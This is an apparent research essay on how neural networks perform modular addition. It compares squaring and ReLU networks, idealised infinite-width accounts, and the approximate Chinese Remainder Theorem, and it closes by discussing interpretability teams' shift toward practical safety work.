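The trained network's outputs were cleaner than those from weights set by the formula. For p = 97, a frequency breakdown of the scores for the answer 6 over all input pairs (a, b) showed one series of peaks for the trained network, corresponding to a + b = 6. The formula's weights also produced weak peaks for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6. The formula doesn't describe how training arranged the phases to cancel these extra waves, so it leaves out part of how the trained network achieves its accuracy.

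Yip and colleagues say that Gromov showed only that the weights are roughly single waves, and that he would need much more evidence to establish that trained networks use his algorithm. This is a little unfair, since he also showed that the phases cluster around the condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. But they are right that similar weights are weak evidence, because two sets of weights can look alike and still differ in the arrangement that makes the leftover waves cancel.

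Squaring does have one advantage that can survive training. Take the neurons of one frequency in a shared-table network, and suppose each has a single wave with input phase φᵢ, output phase ψᵢ and strength sᵢ. The phases can be as irregular as they like. Squaring a wave produces only a constant and a second harmonic, so the neurons affect the logits only through three sums of arrows. The arrows have length sᵢ and point at the angles

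2φᵢ − ψᵢ, ψᵢ and 2φᵢ + ψᵢ

The first sum gives the useful wave and the other two give the leftovers. Each sum is a vector with two coordinates, so six numbers exactly replace the whole group of neurons, however large it is. Computing them takes one pass over the weights, and the sizes of the last two sums measure how far the network is from the ideal.

With ReLU, the linear half adds two more sums, and each further even harmonic adds another two. A short list of sums therefore leaves an error that has to be bounded, so an approximate account is harder to avoid for ReLU than for squaring. But the six numbers for squaring are exact only if every neuron is a single wave, and the noise Gromov measured shows that trained squaring networks don't quite meet that condition.

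### Squaring as a stand-in for ReLU

He and colleagues ran their main experiments with ReLU but did most of their theory with x², which they describe as "a slightly idealized setting". They justify this with the swap test, in which a network trained with ReLU still got every sum right when x² replaced ReLU.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a view in philosophy of science that a false assumption in a model is harmless if replacing it with the truth would barely change the model's predictions. The swap test shows that the substitution meets this criterion for one prediction, namely which answer scores highest in that network. It doesn't show that the theorem about squaring networks also holds for ReLU networks.

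A small example shows that an approximate account doesn't count as a full mechanistic explanation. Three evenly spaced neurons per frequency are enough to satisfy the theorem, which makes 33 neurons for p = 23. Using the same weights, the network gets all 529 sums right with squaring but only 45 with ReLU.

ReLU's linear half causes the failures. Summed over all frequencies, it produces false peaks at −a and −b that are nearly twice as high as the peak at a + b. For 5 + 4, the correct answer is 9, but 18 and 19 score highest because they equal −5 and −4 modulo 23. The 45 successes are the pairs for which one of these false peaks coincides with the correct answer.

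The trained ReLU network avoids this because its phases are more symmetric than the theorem requires. He et al. found that the averages of the waves at φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to zero. The first and third remove ReLU's linear half. Their formal definition includes only the second and fourth, which are all that squaring needs, so it omits a property that the ReLU network depends on.

The definition also requires exactly the same number of neurons at each of the 11 frequencies, which is impossible in the trained network because 512 neurons cannot be divided equally among 11 frequencies. He et al. acknowledge that this balance holds only approximately.

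The substitution also affects the second half of the explanation, which covers how the waves arise. He et al. compare this process to a lottery. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and each frequency has its own height and its own mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. A frequency grows faster when its mismatch is small, and its growth shrinks the mismatch further. If all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest mismatch becomes the neuron's main frequency. The proof assumes that each frequency grows independently of the others, which squaring allows early in training. ReLU mixes the frequencies, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, although trained ReLU neurons also end up with one main frequency.

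The substitution is easier to defend as a first step. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* also describes the philosopher Ernan McMullin's idea of Galilean idealisation, in which scientists simplify a model to make it tractable and can, at least in principle, put the complications back later. Much of that work is already possible here. The harmonics of a clipped cosine supply the missing cancellation conditions, and |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| replaces its square in the logits. The result is a theorem about ReLU with an error term. He et al. have a full explanation of an ideal squaring network and good evidence that their ReLU network selects the answer in much the same way.

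### Is the infinite network a fiction?

A different objection is that the integral seems to describe a network with infinitely many neurons, and no such network exists. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system one is studying, while an idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. For example, if a body has just begun to fall through thin air, the claim that its speed is roughly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, is an approximation. An imaginary second body that falls in a vacuum at a speed of exactly gt is an idealisation.

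A limit can give a good approximation without giving a usable idealisation. Norton gives the example of a sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction into ever longer ellipsoids. The ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, which is a good approximation for long ellipsoids. But the infinitely long shape is a cylinder with a ratio of 2, so it is a poor idealisation of them.

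Infinite networks can fail too. If each new neuron has weights as large as the old ones, the correct answer's logit grows without limit as neurons are added, so the infinite network has no finite logits. Gromov divides the output by the number of neurons, and says he chose this scaling to keep his solution finite at large width. With that scaling and evenly spread phases, a network with one neuron for every possible phase has well-defined logits. These are the limit of the finite networks' logits, so the infinite network is a sound idealisation as far as the logits are concerned.

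Whether an idealisation works depends on the property being studied. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in a study of stacking, but not in a study of floating. The infinite network is a poor stand-in for studying activation functions because it gives a perfect cosine in c for squaring, ReLU and GELU alike, so it doesn't explain why ReLU needs more neurons than squaring.

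One can always drop the second system and keep only the inexact description. Norton calls this demotion and suggested it in a 2011 draft for the infinite systems of statistical physics. It also suits the ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues measured and bounded the difference between a finite sum over trained neurons and an integral. Their result is about the trained network, and it holds whether or not a network with infinitely many neurons exists.

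It is safer to say that the integral describes what the layer does than that computing it is the layer's goal. Their wording sometimes suggests such a goal by describing the layer as approximately computing an integral. But training rewards correct answers, and the loss contains no integral. A network can even have exact pizza logits when its sums differ from the integral, as happens with ReLU and p evenly spaced neurons per frequency.

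Any such description needs to be checked against the real network. The most demanding check would reverse the idealisation completely by putting all 512 neurons back. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that the standard philosophical account of de-idealisation has become too idealised, and that scientists can justify their use of a model without a full reversal. An error bound is a justification of this kind, since it covers every input but doesn't restore the individual phases to the formula.

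### Small errors can hide a mechanism

The best argument against accepting approximate explanations comes from the same network. The pizza formula fit the full logits with an R² of 0.86. Yip and colleagues took this imperfect fit as a sign that their analysis was "importantly incomplete", and then found the second wave, which they would have missed if they had accepted the approximation.

An average such as R² can make an omission like this look minor. In the earlier calculation, where the second wave is one sixth as high as the main one, it supplies about half of the logits' height when a and b are 150° apart, and nearly all of it when they are almost opposite. About a sixth of all pairs are at least 150° apart at any one frequency, and for those pairs the missing term contributes at least as much to the logits' height as the term the formula describes.

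An approximation error is harmless for explaining which answer the network ranks first if a bound on every input shows that the error is too small to change that answer. But explaining why the logits depend so little on a − b still requires the second wave.

The part of the network that a bound covers also matters. Yip and colleagues proved a bound for the |x|/2 half of ReLU and each neuron's main wave. The second wave acts mainly through the other half, x/2, so the bound could be valid even if the second wave went unnoticed. A bound on the difference between the pizza formula and the network's full logits would have revealed the second wave, because the formula and the logits differ greatly for nearly opposite pairs, and any valid bound would have to be at least as large as that difference.

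The shape of an error is also informative. The error from the second wave changes smoothly with a − b and always has the same sign for nearly opposite pairs, which strongly suggests a systematic cause. The quadrature error depends on where the neurons' phases happen to lie and would change if they moved. Neither test can prove that nothing is hidden, but an approximate account is much more convincing when someone has looked for a pattern in what it misses, as Yip and colleagues did.

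### Do different circuits share one algorithm?

One could also defend an approximate account by saying that the missing details don't belong in the explanation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) set aside how individual weights compute the answer. They argue that clock and pizza networks are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

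The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

This doesn't work for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. For p = 7 and frequency 2, the numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. The sum 5 + 4 then works like this:

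| Frequency | Answers with a positive score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 0 |

Each frequency narrows the answer to three neighbouring candidates, and only 2 appears in every row.

This picture explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies at p = 59 give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads every other answer by more than 10% of the correct answer's score. For a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. Their trained networks with learned embeddings followed the same logarithmic trend. One-hot networks with a single hidden layer learned all the available frequencies, but adding a second hidden layer reduced the number sharply.

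The experiments covered ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. First-layer neurons were replaced with fitted waves, and later-layer neurons with sums of waves. Across a wide range of training settings, these replacements didn't reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is composite, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that form exact cosets, much as one would expect from the ordinary theorem.

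The abstraction explains less about ReLU. The theorem about frequencies assumes that the logits are already sums of clean cosines, which is the step the integral was meant to explain. A second theorem is that first-layer neurons with wave-shaped weights activate on approximate cosets. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues say that all sinusoidal functions satisfy it, and they attribute the short proof to the power of their definition.

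A definition this broad also fits networks that fail. Shifting the phases of the 33-neuron ReLU network by about 5° puts them on whole steps of the circle, which gives its neurons exactly the form that McCracken and colleagues assume. The shifted network uses every frequency, and its neurons activate on approximate cosets. By the same calculation as before, it still gets most sums wrong, because three neurons per frequency are too few to cancel ReLU's linear half.

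McCracken and colleagues list the number of neurons needed per frequency as an open problem. They expect a solution to require careful arguments about ReLU, and believe that interpretability researchers need it to fully understand a task. The harmonics already determine this number for evenly spaced single-wave neurons, but for the irregular phases that training produces, it depends on how well the particular phases cancel. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why the number of frequencies drops when a network gains a layer or learned embeddings, and they ask whether such networks learn something that everyone has missed.

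In the networks they trained, waves at secondary frequencies became less common as width increased, and single waves fitted the neurons better. If the same is true of the second wave, at twice the main frequency, in networks with constant attention, the pizza formula should fit very wide networks better than it fitted the one with 512 neurons. The second wave would then be more a correction that narrower networks learn than a part of the general method. Not all departures fade with width, since the third harmonic grew in Swaroop's networks with separate tables.

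McCracken and colleagues use David Marr's levels of analysis, from cognitive science, to make sense of earlier disagreements. The computational level is what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is how it solves it, and the implementational level is how the parts physically carry this out. McCracken and colleagues place their own algorithm at the computational level, but it fits better at the algorithmic level, because every network that adds correctly solves the same problem.

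The scheme also resolves much of the dispute about squaring and ReLU. At the algorithmic level, the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They place numbers on circles, rotate by the sum and score each candidate by its distance from the result. An approximate account can be complete at this level because its errors don't change any of these steps. At the implementational level, the networks differ in which harmonics arise and how the neurons cancel them. The exact formula for squaring can't replace an account of ReLU at this level, and the account of ReLU still lacks a tight bound and doesn't explain the weakest waves.

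### Full explanation as a research goal

Modular addition is about as simple as a learned task can be, and it has taken researchers years to get this far. Large models are far more complicated, and some groups that study them no longer treat full explanation as the main goal.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction. His reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output, and that investigators increasingly need to find out why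 a model misbehaved.

A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Its first listed author, Neel Nanda, also led the 2023 study that found the clock algorithm.

These decisions about where to spend effort don't settle what a full explanation is, but they make sense if an explanation only has to be accurate enough for the question at hand. A monitor that usually catches a problem can be useful even if nobody understands the whole model. But a worst-case guarantee requires a bound, on every input, on the effect of any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, because that part could otherwise change the result.
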